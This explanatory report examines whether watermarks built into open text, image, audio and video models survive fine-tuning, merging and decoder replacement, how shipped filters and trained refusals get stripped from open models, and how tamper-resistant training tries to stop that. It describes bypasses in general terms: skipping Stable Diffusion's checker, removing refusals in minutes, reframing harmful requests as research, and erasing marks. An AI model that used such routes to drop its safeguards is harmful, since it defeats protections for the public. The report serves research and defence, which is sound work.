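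A longer initial training run makes the watermark more durable. When the researchers used 160 million tokens of training text instead of 64 million, detection after 1,500 fine-tuning steps rose from 37% to 72%. Perplexity also rose, from 4.2 to 5.3 (the unmarked model's was 3.6), so part of the gain came with a loss of fluency. Longer training may also stop helping after a point. When Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a green list into GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the mark was no more durable after several billion tokens than after about 1.4 billion.

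OpenStamp, by Bakshi and colleagues, stores 254 green lists in the model's last layer. An added matrix turns the model's internal representation of the text so far into a choice among these lists. Contexts with similar meanings tend to lead to the same list, which helps the mark survive paraphrasing. The detector compares a text's probability under the marked model with its probability under the private, unmarked one.

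OpenStamp weakened throughout an attempt to erase it from Llama 2 7B with 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text (about 60 million tokens), but it remained easier to detect than GaussMark, the distilled green list or the biases of Christ and colleagues. It also survived quantization almost perfectly. Replacing the layer that carries the mark left the model much worse at predicting text. After a new layer was trained on 800 million tokens, the model still had a perplexity of 352, compared with 15 for the watermarked version.

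These results don't show whether OpenStamp lasts longer than OpenMark, because Bakshi and colleagues used LoRA, while the OpenMark tests changed all the weights. Even similar tests can give different results. Gloaguen and colleagues still detected the distilled green list in 55% of passages from Llama 2 7B after 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on a mathematics dataset. *OpenMarkX* reports 23% for Llama 3 8B after 1,500 steps on the same dataset.

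Bakshi and colleagues also fine-tuned their marked models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers, as a developer might when building a chatbot. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector still caught every marked news passage from Llama 2 7B, but only 70% of its answers to instructions. For Mistral 7B, another small open model, it caught 45% of the answers. With the biases of Christ and colleagues, the detection rates for answers were 71% for Llama and 59% for Mistral. With the distilled green list, the rate for Llama fell to 9%.

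### Practising for merges

In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) train a model to keep its watermark through thousands of simulated merges. At each training step, they temporarily blend the marked model with its unmarked original, with the marked model supplying a random share between 10% and 100%. They then adjust the marked model so that the blend produces the watermark.

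The method worked best in the simplest test, an even merge with the unmarked original. The merge cut detection of two ordinary distilled watermarks in Llama 3.1 8B, one of them Aaronson's, from almost 90% to 7% and 2%. With the new training, detection stayed at 88% and 87%. All figures are at a 1% false-positive rate.

A more realistic test merged two fine-tuned descendants of the marked model, one trained on German and the other on mathematics. With the two models weighted equally, the detector found the watermark in 47% of English passages, 70% of German passages and 53% of mathematics answers. With ordinary distillation, the respective rates were 35%, 22% and 8%. The training simulated only plain weighted averages, but detection also improved with two more complicated merging methods.

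The improvement also held when Scharff and colleagues merged the marked model with one fine-tuned descendant and then merged the result with another. With one of the more complicated methods, the detector caught 42% of English passages, 40% of German ones and 35% of mathematics answers, compared with 32%, 10% and 6% for ordinary distillation. It still missed more than half of the text in each category.

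The new training's main weakness is that it barely protects the watermark against fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on German alone cut detection from 98% to 34% in English and from 99% to 17% in German, about the same as with ordinary distillation. The later merges sometimes recovered part of the signal, because both merged models came from the same watermarked model.

One response is to put the watermark back after fine-tuning. WAPITI, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, takes the weight changes that carry a watermark in the base model and adds them to a fine-tuned version. A company could use it on its own specialised models without repeating the distillation. But someone has to choose to do this each time, so WAPITI can't ensure that models modified by strangers stay watermarked. Gloaguen and colleagues also criticise its evaluation because it didn't check for the watermark in the kind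 of text the fine-tuned models were meant to write.

### What a detection rate means for one document

Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays, 100 of which came from a model watermarked with OpenMark and later fine-tuned for 1,500 steps. At the 5% false-positive rate, the detector catches 37 of the 100 and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900, so more than half of the essays it flags did not come from the model.

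The 1% threshold wrongly flags fewer students' essays but misses more of the model's. The detector catches 17 essays and wrongly flags 9, so about a third of the flagged essays didn't come from the model. The absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a student wrote an essay, because 83 of the 974 unflagged essays (8.5%) came from the model, compared with 10% of all the essays. If nobody had modified the model, the same threshold would have caught 92 essays and still wrongly flagged 9.

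This example assumes that the false-positive rate is accurate for student essays. The developer can calculate that rate for a green list, but OpenStamp's scores on unmarked text vary with who or what wrote it. The developer therefore has to set the threshold from samples of unmarked text, and the error rate may differ for other kinds of writing.

Short texts are harder to judge than long ones. *OpenMarkX* measures the effect on an unmodified Granite 4.2 3B, with a false-positive rate of about 1%. The detector caught 30% of watermarked texts at 25 tokens, 72% at 50, 94% at 100 and all of them at 200, the length that most of these studies use. A threshold set for 200 tokens would have wrongly flagged 22% of 25-token human texts.

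Predictable text is hard to watermark at any length. Bakshi and colleagues found this with Python code, where the language's rules determine much of what comes next. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, OpenStamp's detector caught 92% of code samples from one model and 84% from the other, compared with near-perfect results on several kinds of prose. The distilled green list's detector caught only 13% and 20% of the code samples.

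### Effects on quality and safety

The more durable marks still make a model's writing less natural, as measured by perplexity. In tests by Scharff and colleagues, the unmarked Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 3.8 in English. Ordinary distillation raised it to 5.4, and training for merges raised it to 5.7. The model trained for merges solved 81.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, down from 85.0%. OpenStamp raised the perplexity of Microsoft's phi-4 from 6.2 to 7.1, and that of the much smaller SmolLM2 from 20.3 to 29.9.

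Most of these watermarked models lose little accuracy on standard tests. OpenMark lowered Llama 3 8B's score by at most 0.43 percentage points on any of four reasoning benchmarks. But when researchers applied OpenMark to an agent, a model that works through a task in several steps, the agent's accuracy was 8.4% lower than the unmarked version's. Agents may be more sensitive because an unusual early choice can affect every later step.

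Watermarks may also affect whether a model follows its safety rules. Press reports in September 2026, including *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable* (Hale, 2026), raised this concern based on *The Provenance Tax*, a study by Lasso Security, which sells AI security products. The company tested SynthID-Text on six models and found that the watermark changed how correctly they used software tools. It also weakened their refusals under prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to manipulate a model with malicious instructions. On some models, the watermark changed behaviour more than changing the temperature did.

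This doesn't make every watermarked model less safe, as Nová points out in *AI watermarky mohou měnit chování chatbotů*, a Czech report on the research. The results also can't be applied directly to marks in the weights, because SynthID-Text adds its watermark during decoding. Marks in the weights raise a separate concern because developers usually add them through further training, and even harmless fine-tuning can erode a model's safety training. The durability studies measured fluency and benchmark scores but not refusals, so they don't show whether adding these marks has that effect.

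Outsiders would struggle to check whether a watermark survives changes to the model. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) argue in *Watermarks Without Verification* that no public tool can test the watermarks in closed services, so nobody can currently verify users' complaints about them or the companies' assurances. Open weights only partly solve this problem. With GaussMark and OpenStamp, the unmarked model stays private, so outsiders can test the marked version but can't compare it with the unmarked one.

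### Small models and separate changes

Most of the durability tests use models with 3 to 8 billion weights, from families released in 2023 and 2024. Kimi K3.1 Pro is nearly 400 times the size of the largest of these. Scharff and colleagues expect their method to extend to larger models without much difficulty, but they haven't tried it. Gloaguen and colleagues are more cautious about their own attempt to strengthen a mark with extra training. They tested it only on GPT-2, and the training would be expensive on much larger models.

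The tests also mostly apply one change at a time, while real models go through several. Scharff and colleagues came closest to real use by fine-tuning models and then merging them two or three times, but they didn't quantize the result. The OpenStamp experiments covered fine-tuning and quantization but not merging. Gloaguen and colleagues left out fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it text to imitate, because it was then less common among open models.

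OpenMark slows the damage from fine-tuning, and Scharff and colleagues' method protects against merging, but nobody has reported training one model with both. *OpenMarkX* acknowledges that no mark in the weights can survive unlimited changes, so even a successful combination would have a limit.

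## Do watermarks built into image, audio and video generators last?

Watermarks built into image, audio and video generators usually survive edits to the finished file, but someone can remove them from the model by training it further or replacing one of its parts.

An image has far more room for a hidden signal than a paragraph does. A 200-token passage contains only 200 word choices, and readers notice odd ones. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and small changes to most of them are invisible, so developers can hide a message of 48 bits (ones and zeros) or more in it.

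Most current image and video generators also work in two stages. A large network produces a compressed description of the picture, called a latent, and a smaller network, the decoder, turns the latent into pixels. Many speech and music models have a similar decoder for sound. A developer can train the decoder to watermark everything it produces because it is a neural network with its own weights, unlike the software that picks words for a language model.

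### A message in the decoder

The original open release of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, used separate software to add the watermark, and users could disable it by changing a single line of code. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) moved the watermark into the decoder's weights in *The Stable Signature*.

They first trained two networks together. One hid a 48-bit message in a picture, and the other, the extractor, learned to read it after crops, compression and other edits. They then kept only the extractor.

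Next, they chose one fixed message and fine-tuned the image generator's decoder. At each step, the decoder rebuilt a picture from its latent, and the extractor tried to read the message. Training reduced a combined error:

L = Lₘ + λLᵢ

Lₘ measures how much the extracted bits differ from the chosen message, Lᵢ measures how visibly the picture differs from the original decoder's version, and λ (lambda) sets the balance between them. This stage left the main network unchanged, used fewer than 500 images and took about a minute on one graphics chip. The decoder learned to put the signal mostly in textured areas, where people don't notice it.

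To check a picture, the developer runs the extractor and counts how many of the 48 bits match the model's message. Bits from an unmarked picture should behave like coin flips, so about 24 will match. The chance of at least 41 matches is

P = [C(48,41) + C(48,42) + … + C(48,48)] / 2⁴⁸

where C(48,k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits match. The top line adds up to about 87.8 million and the bottom line is about 281 trillion, so P is about 3 in 10 million. A website that checked a billion unmarked pictures would wrongly flag about 310 of them. According to Fernandez and colleagues, the best detector they knew of that didn't rely on a watermark would wrongly flag about 10 million, and would catch only half of the generated pictures.

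The calculation fails if unmarked pictures produce some bit values more often than others. The extractor had this bias at first, and the researchers had to correct it before they could rely on the formula.

At an even stricter threshold, which only one unmarked picture in a billion would pass, the extractor caught 99% of unedited images, 84% of those cropped to a tenth of their size, and 65% of those that were cropped, brightened and compressed. Most of the durability tests for text used thresholds that wrongly flag 1% or 5% of unmarked passages.

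### Retraining or replacing the decoder

Fernandez and colleagues tried to remove the message by fine-tuning the decoder further, but the images developed visible flaws before the message became hard to read. In *Stable Signature is Unstable*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) later removed the message from a marked copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 while preserving image quality.

Researchers disagree about how easily users can replace a decoder. *An Efficient and Effective Watermarking Scheme* (Huang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) argues that the decoder is a safe place for a mark because the model can't produce a video without one. But *Latent Watermarking of Audio Generative Models* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) points out that audio decoders take fairly few resources to train and replace. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues,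 2026) also lists replacement as a weakness of marks in image decoders, and recommends marking the main network if an unmarked decoder is already public.

The evidence suggests that built-in watermarks don't last, at least where a compatible unmarked decoder exists. Swapping it in for the marked decoder removes the whole message, and the pictures should look as good as before because the developer trained the marked decoder to imitate the unmarked one.

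Fernandez and colleagues also proposed giving each customer a copy with its own message, so that the developer could trace misuse. This doesn't work for an ordinary open release, in which everyone downloads the same file. Merging copies also interferes with tracing. When the researchers averaged two copies with different messages, the bits on which the messages agreed survived, and the rest came out at random. Two random messages agree on about 24 of 48 bits, and about 12 more would match by chance, so the merged model would match either message on about 36 bits, too few to pass the threshold of 41.

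### Learning the mark from training data

A developer can avoid relying on the decoder by watermarking the training data, so that the main network learns to reproduce the mark. San Roman and colleagues did this with MusicGen, a music generator that works with sound in compressed form. They first trained a watermark to survive that compression, because the model could not learn a signal that compression removed. They then marked 20,000 hours of licensed music and trained new versions of MusicGen on it.

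This watermark carries no message, so detection can only show whether it is present. The detector caught 98.6% of 15-second clips from the smaller model and wrongly flagged about 2 in 10,000 unmarked clips. Listeners rated the sound quality at 84.1 out of 100, compared with 83.7 for a model trained on unmarked music. The difference is well within the margin of error.

The mark also survived a change of decoder. With one replacement decoder, the detector still caught 98.0% of marked clips at a similarly low false-positive rate. With another, it caught 95.1% but wrongly flagged 4.3% of unmarked clips.

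Fine-tuning damaged the watermark more. San Roman and colleagues trained the smaller model on a different, unmarked music collection for a tenth as long as the original training. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the detection rate fell from 98.3% to 76.5% with the gentlest settings and to less than 2% with the most aggressive ones.

They argue that removing the mark this way may not be worthwhile. As the mark faded, the Fréchet Audio Distance, for which lower is better, rose from 2.1 to about 3.7. A model trained from scratch on the new collection scored 3.8, so someone with that much music might gain little by starting from the marked model. However, the score partly measures how closely the output resembles the original music collection. Some of the increase may come from the model learning a different style, so it doesn't prove that removing the mark made the music worse.

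Other experiments confirm that generators pick up marks from their training data. Epple, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models*, found that even some inaudible marks noticeably changed a model's output. *Hidden Echoes Survive Training in Audio To Audio Generative Instrument Models* (2024) reports that simple echoes hidden in recordings can reappear in generated sound. Both studies were meant to help people find out whether a model had been trained on their recordings. The same effect could accidentally put one company's watermark into another's model, much as distillation can copy a text watermark.

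The main drawback of San Roman and colleagues' method is that the developer has to train the model from scratch. The method is therefore impractical for existing models, and expensive for a developer who wants to change the watermark with each version.

### A choice of weak points in image models

DistSeal, which Rebuffi and colleagues introduced in January 2026, can add a watermark to an existing image model. They trained a network to add a 64-bit message to latents, then used it to teach either the main network or the decoder to add the mark. They tested both options on two research models that draw objects from a fixed list of categories.

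One of these is a diffusion model, which builds a picture by gradually removing noise. The extractor read 94.8% of the bits correctly when the mark was in the model's main network and 96.8% when it was in the decoder, averaged over edits such as cropping, rotation and compression. Guessing would get 50% right. Marking the main network damaged image quality less than marking the decoder. On a common measure where lower is better, the unmarked model scored 10.7, compared with 10.9 for the marked main network and 11.5 for the marked decoder. In the other model, which builds a picture piece by piece, the extractor read 89% to 91% of the bits correctly.

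DistSeal's decoder watermark survived editing better than Stable Signature's. Rebuffi and colleagues used each method to train the diffusion model's decoder to embed the same watermark. After several edits applied together, the extractor recovered 91% of the bits with DistSeal and at most 78% with Stable Signature.

They also fine-tuned the marked main networks as a hobbyist might, using LoRA and 50 unmarked pictures from a single category. After 2,500 steps with gentle settings, the extractor still read 82% of the bits from the diffusion model and 76% from the other. With more aggressive settings, it read 70% and 65%.

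The mark is weaker than these percentages suggest. At 82%, about 52 of the 64 bits match, which would happen by chance in only about 2 of every 10 million unmarked pictures. At 70%, about 45 match, so a website that lowered its threshold far enough to catch a typical picture from this model would wrongly flag about 1 in every 1,300 unmarked pictures.

A developer might want to mark both the main network and the decoder, because fine-tuning the main network doesn't affect a mark in the decoder and replacing the decoder doesn't remove a mark from the main network. But watermarks can interfere with each other. When Rebuffi and colleagues added another watermark to finished pictures from the marked diffusion model, the share of DistSeal bits they could read fell by 7 to 8 percentage points. It fell by less than one point for the other model. They didn't combine DistSeal's own two marks in these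 tests.

### Speech, music and video

*P2Mark* (Ren, Yi and colleagues, 2025) watermarks generated speech by training a small set of extra weights that can carry any message and merging them into the decoder before release. The developer can then give each version a new message without retraining. The extractor read 16-bit and 32-bit messages almost perfectly, but longer messages reduced sound quality. With one decoder, a standard speech-quality score fell from 3.25 to 3.21 with 16 bits and to 3.04 with 32.

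Ren and colleagues claim that users can't remove the mark, even with the model's code and weights. Merging prevents users from deleting the mark as a separate component, but it doesn't stop them from using another decoder. *MusicMark* (2026), a scheme for music, leaves the original model unchanged and adds the mark through an adapter that runs alongside it. An open release would therefore also give users the unmarked model, unless the developer could merge the adapter into it.

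Video watermarks have to survive compression and missing frames as well as edits to single pictures. *Video Signature* (2025) trains the decoder to put a message in every frame while keeping neighbouring frames consistent. Huang and colleagues' VidMark instead spreads the message across a whole clip. They first trained a network to hide messages in existing videos. With 96-bit messages, its extractor read at least 96% of the bits correctly after each edit they tried, including compression, blurring and dropped frames.

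Huang and colleagues then used the extractor to fine-tune the last few layers of the decoders in three kinds of open video model: Stable Video Diffusion, Open-Sora and Wan. The extractor read over 99% of the watermark's bits in the generated videos. They also report that the mark strongly resisted attacks on the models. Like other decoder marks, it depends on users keeping the marked decoder.

Huang and colleagues also show how a developer can detect a badly faded watermark by combining results from many videos. If the extractor reads only 55% of a 96-bit message correctly, about 53 bits match, and at least that many would match by chance in nearly one unmarked video in five. Over 100 videos, the same rate gives 5,280 matches out of 9,600, while chance would give about 4,800, with a standard deviation of 49. The excess of almost ten standard deviations is very strong evidence that the videos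 came from the marked model.

This could help a developer prove that another company's service runs on its model, but it wouldn't help a viewer who has only one clip. It also requires care, because if unmarked videos tend to match certain bits, those matches would add up too. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that extractors can have this bias, but report that it didn't make their tests unreliable.

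### Users who want no mark

These marks work best when users have no reason to remove them. If someone runs the released model and posts a picture online, the hidden message will usually still be readable, even after cropping and compression. A mark in the decoder should also survive when a hobbyist fine-tunes the main network to draw in a new style. These marks could help honest users and services comply with rules like California's, which require hidden disclosures in some AI-made media.

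Someone who wants an unmarked picture can attack the part of the model that carries the watermark, or use a model without one. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for six image and video generators that earlier research had linked to deepfakes, including FLUX and Wan, and found no mention of any method for tracing a model or its output. The developers may have used such methods without reporting them, but users probably have unmarked alternatives. Casper and colleagues also note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material, so some of the worst misuse already involves altered models.

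A determined user can also remove the watermark from one image at a time, and the impossibility argument of Zhang and colleagues suggests that no watermark can fully prevent this. Fernandez and colleagues found that general-purpose tools couldn't erase the watermark without noticeably damaging the image, but that someone with the extractor could erase it with less damage. That person could also add the watermark to a real photograph to make it look AI-generated. The developer therefore has to keep the extractor private, so outsiders can't check images without the developer's help.

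## What happens to filters and refusals that ship with an open model?

Anyone who runs an open model can switch off the filter that comes with it, and removing the model's trained refusals can take less than ten minutes. Both safeguards still protect people who leave them in place.

### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

Stable Diffusion's public release in August 2022 came with a "safety checker" to block explicit pictures. The developers didn't document how the checker worked, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues figured it out from the public code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022).

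The checker runs after the model has finished a picture. It relies on CLIP, a network from OpenAI that turns pictures and phrases into long lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture and a phrase that describes it should get similar embeddings. The checker compares the picture's embedding with 17 stored ones, each of which stands for a forbidden concept, using a measure called cosine similarity:

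cos(e, c) = e·c / (‖e‖ ‖c‖)

Here e is the picture's embedding and c is the concept's. The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, which roughly means they have nothing in common. Each of the 17 concepts has its own threshold, and if the result for any concept exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black image.

If a picture is close to any of three additional embeddings, the checker becomes stricter by lowering the thresholds for all 17 concepts. For example, a picture that scores 0.19 for a concept with a threshold of 0.20 would normally pass, but the checker would block it if the threshold fell to 0.18.

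The developers published the concepts only as numbers. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 exactly by testing candidate words, and found very close matches for the other two. All 17 were sexual, and the three that triggered stricter checking described children. No concept covered violence or gore, so the checker let through violent pictures, even of children. It also blocked harmless pictures. When the researchers asked for pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15, but none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman.

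The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The secrecy mostly hurt people who wanted the filter to work. Someone building a children's drawing app, for example, could not have known that it needed a second filter for violence.

A longer list of concepts would have made the checker more accurate but no harder to remove. The model finishes the picture before the checker scans it, and whoever runs the software can skip the scan. The same was true of the watermarking software that came with Stable Diffusion.

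### Guard models and the people who want them

Developers of open language models now often release a guard model alongside them, such as Meta's Llama Guard. A guard model is a second, usually smaller language model that reads the user's prompt, the main model's answer or both, and judges whether they break a set of written rules. It can consider context that a list of 17 concepts would miss, but anyone running the main model can leave it out just as easily.

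Guard models are most useful to companies that run an open model for other people. A bank that builds a customer chatbot controls the server, so its customers can't switch the filter off. For those customers, the filter works much as it would in a closed service. Using a guard model also saves the bank from building its own filter. AISI adds that filters can prevent accidental harm and stop some unsophisticated misuse, since not everyone who downloads a model knows how to change its software.

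When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it described systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks. Baptista and Chen reported that critics object that such safeguards become harder to enforce once others can download and alter the model.

GLM-5.3's safeguards weren't strong to begin with. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and has an interest in the comparison, but a US government assessment also found weaknesses in the previous model's safeguards. In July 2026, CAISI called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed" and found that its safeguards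 allowed it to help develop cyberattacks.

Some open models refuse far more reliably. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports a pilot study in which Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The safest models were Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. The study tested the models as their developers released them, so Falcon3's good score doesn't show how it would behave after someone altered it.

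### Why refusals can disappear while knowledge stays

A language model gains most of its knowledge early in training, from trillions of tokens of text. Refusal training comes later and is much shorter. The developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining, until it declines similar requests. This changes what the model does with its knowledge but leaves most of the knowledge in the weights. A model that has learned enough chemistry to help a student still has that knowledge after it learns to decline questions about poisons.

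Hadley treats capability and willingness as separate things to measure. In the pilot study, models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose. When the testers presented the same requests as research, compliance rose to 42%. The technical content hadn't changed, so the models must have been able to answer many of the requests they had refused. In another 15% of responses, the model began with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the material anyway.

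Whether a model refuses a request also seems to depend on a small part of its internal machinery. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, which found that models became much more willing to answer without that part. This helps explain why removing refusals can be quick and can leave most of a model's abilities intact. Teaching a model a subject it had never learned would take far more data and computing.

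The reported costs are low even for large models:

- Researchers cut the refusal rate of an open model with 70 billion weights to about 1% for less than $200, according to Hadley.
- Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards cost Anthropic's researchers about $1,200, according to Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post about their work.

Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3, with its safeguards removed, complied with every harmful request in one set of Anthropic's tests. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, two altered models that strangers had put online complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

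A model that complies doesn't always give correct or useful answers. Hadley notes that removing refusals can make a model perform worse and change its behaviour in other ways. Hadley also notes that removal gets harder as models get larger, but researchers have removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. Most people couldn't run a model that big at home, but a company could alter it once and sell access over the internet.

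Refusal training does little to prevent this because it wasn't designed to withstand changes to the weights. Developers who want a lasting safeguard have to make refusals harder to separate from the model's useful abilities, or keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

### How often people remove refusals

In May 2026, the *Financial Times* and Alice, an AI safety company, tested how easily people could get open models without safeguards. The Irish Times reported the results in *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The *Financial Times* used a free tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. Such a quick change is very unlikely to have added this information, so it was probably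 already in the weights.

The newspaper timed only Llama, although its headline suggests that the ten-minute figure also applies to Google's model. The test of Google's model used a version of Gemma 3 that had already lost its safeguards. That version answered a question about releasing a toxic gas indoors, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. The tool's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the newspaper that he had removed the safeguards from the newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

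Google called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it tests its open models thoroughly before release. Meta declined to comment. GitHub, which hosts the tool, said it allows code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps the security community overall.

Weidmann also told the newspaper that people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads between them. These are his own figures, and there are probably far fewer users than downloads, because one person or automated system can download a model many times.

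Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. This is well under 1% of the models on the site. The count leaves out altered models that their uploaders didn't label, and it may include several versions of the same model or models that still refuse some requests. The uploader of one altered GLM-5.3 says that it still declines 7.5% of harmful requests.

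Hugging Face bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but an altered model isn't necessarily designed for either. In early October 2026, the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Another altered GLM-5.3 from the same uploader stayed up, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The company didn't explain to Stokel-Walker why it removed one model but left up others that were also advertised for hacking.

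People have legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to fight off an attacker in July 2026 after a closed commercial model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing, such as an explanation of how a piece of malware works, and a model can't easily tell them apart. Weidmann says that removing refusals simply turns a model into "an answering machine". Most users may want that, but the few who want help with a crime can download the same model.

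### Abuse imagery from open image models

The best-documented harm from altered open models is child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and works to remove such material online, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for offenders who make this material. These systems run on offenders' own computers, without moderation or any outside record of their requests.

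Offenders also share versions trained for abuse. In December 2025, the charity's analysts found 202 such models on one dark-web forum, some of which reproduced the likenesses of known victims. Offenders have trained freely available models on images of the childhood abuse of one survivor, whom the charity calls Olivia and who is now in her twenties.

Analysts found 3,443 AI-generated child sexual abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says that the release of several open-source video models in 2025 may have contributed to the rise, but that the count also depends on where analysts look and what the public reports.

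The number of still images the charity found fell in 2025, then rose. Its two-year total implies that it found roughly 7,000 in 2024. It found 4,512 in 2025 and 6,310 in the first half of 2026, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). The fall may be partly due to offenders moving to video, a shift the charity's analysts say they have seen. The true totals are certainly higher, because offenders also keep material on their own devices and share it through encrypted networks that analysts can't see.

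These counts don't record which model produced each image or whether that model originally came with a filter, so they can't show how much abuse an irremovable filter would have prevented. Stable Diffusion's checker was strictest about sexual images of children, and because it examined finished pictures, it could in principle have blocked some output even from models retrained for abuse. But an offender can run the model without the checker and lose none of its capabilities.

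Offenders' choices are better evidence that control over the software matters. The charity's analysts have seen offenders warn one another against making abuse imagery with cloud services, and some forums ban users who try. The offenders mostly cite surveillance and stored records that could identify them. So closed services deter them partly because the operator can see what they do, which even a perfect filter inside a downloaded model wouldn't make possible.

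Rando and colleagues argued in 2022 that removing sexual content from an image model's training data would probably prevent more misuse than any filter on its output. An offender can't switch off that safeguard, but can still train the model on the missing material, as the custom models on the dark-web forum show. The effectiveness of a safeguard inside the weights therefore depends on how much data and work that training takes.

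## Can training make a model's safeguards hard to remove?

Special training can make a model's safeguards slower to remove, but researchers who have tested these models thoroughly have still removed the safeguards. Ordinary refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so a little fine-tuning can bring the harmful behaviour back. In tamper-resistant training, developers try to find weights that will resist such fine-tuning after release.

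Let θ be the released weights, U(θ) a score for the model's usefulness and S(θ) a score for its safety. Ordinary safety training raises S(θ). Tamper-resistant training tries to raise the score the model will have after an attacker has fine-tuned it. If A(θ) stands for the weights after attack A, the developer's goal is to

maximise the lowest S(A(θ)) over all affordable attacks A, while keeping U(θ) close to its original value.

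If the model didn't have to remain useful, the developer could easily solve the problem by overwriting the weights with random numbers. The problem is hard because the developer can train the model against only a few of the attacks an attacker could choose.

### Practising against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, turned this goal into a training method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning (training meant to remove knowledge), and repeats four steps:

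1. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, using an attack drawn at random from a prepared set.
2. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy has become.
3. Work out how to change the original weights so that the attacked copy would have been safer.
4. Work out which changes would keep the original model useful, combine the two sets of changes, and update the original.

Over many rounds, this reduces a combined error:

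λ₁ · E[L_TR(A(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

E means the average over the simulated attacks. L_TR measures how unsafe the attacked copies are. L_retain is measured on harmless text, and is the sum of how badly the model predicts that text and how far its internal activity has moved from the starting model's. The two λs set the balance between L_TR and L_retain. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set them to 4 and 1, and ran 750 rounds. The formula averages over attacks, although the goal concerns the worst case, and it covers only the attacks in the prepared set.

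Doing the third step exactly would take a lot of computation, because the attacked copy depends on all 64 steps of the attack. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed amount added to each weight. If lowering a weight in the attacked copy would make that copy safer, TAR lowers the same weight in the original.

The training worked better when L_TR rewarded entropy in the attacked copy than when it rewarded errors in predicting dangerous text. Entropy measures how evenly the copy spreads its probabilities over the possible next words, and a copy that gives every word about the same probability has recovered nothing useful. With this version, the simulated attacker eventually failed at every step. When L_TR rewarded prediction errors instead, the model learned to produce huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

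Researchers tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons but leave out the most dangerous details, and random guessing would score 25%. The unprotected model answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly, and TAR reduced this to 28.1%. Across 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, accuracy rose to an average of 35.2%, compared with 61.3% for the best rival method.

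TAR also lowered the model's accuracy on unrelated subjects, from 67.3% to 54.7% in the biosecurity version and by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three versions. It helped much less with refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

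### Turning harmful knowledge into noise

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Refusal training mostly leaves the representations of harmful text intact, so an attacker only has to reconnect them to the model's output. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to scramble them instead. Their method, RepNoise, reduces

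L = ℓ_stability + α·ℓ_noise − β·ℓ_ascent

The first term is the model's error on harmless text, which should stay low. The second measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise. The third is the model's error on harmful text, which training increases because the term has a minus sign. If the representations of two different harmful texts both look like noise, the later layers can't distinguish between the texts, and an attacker should have little useful information to work with.

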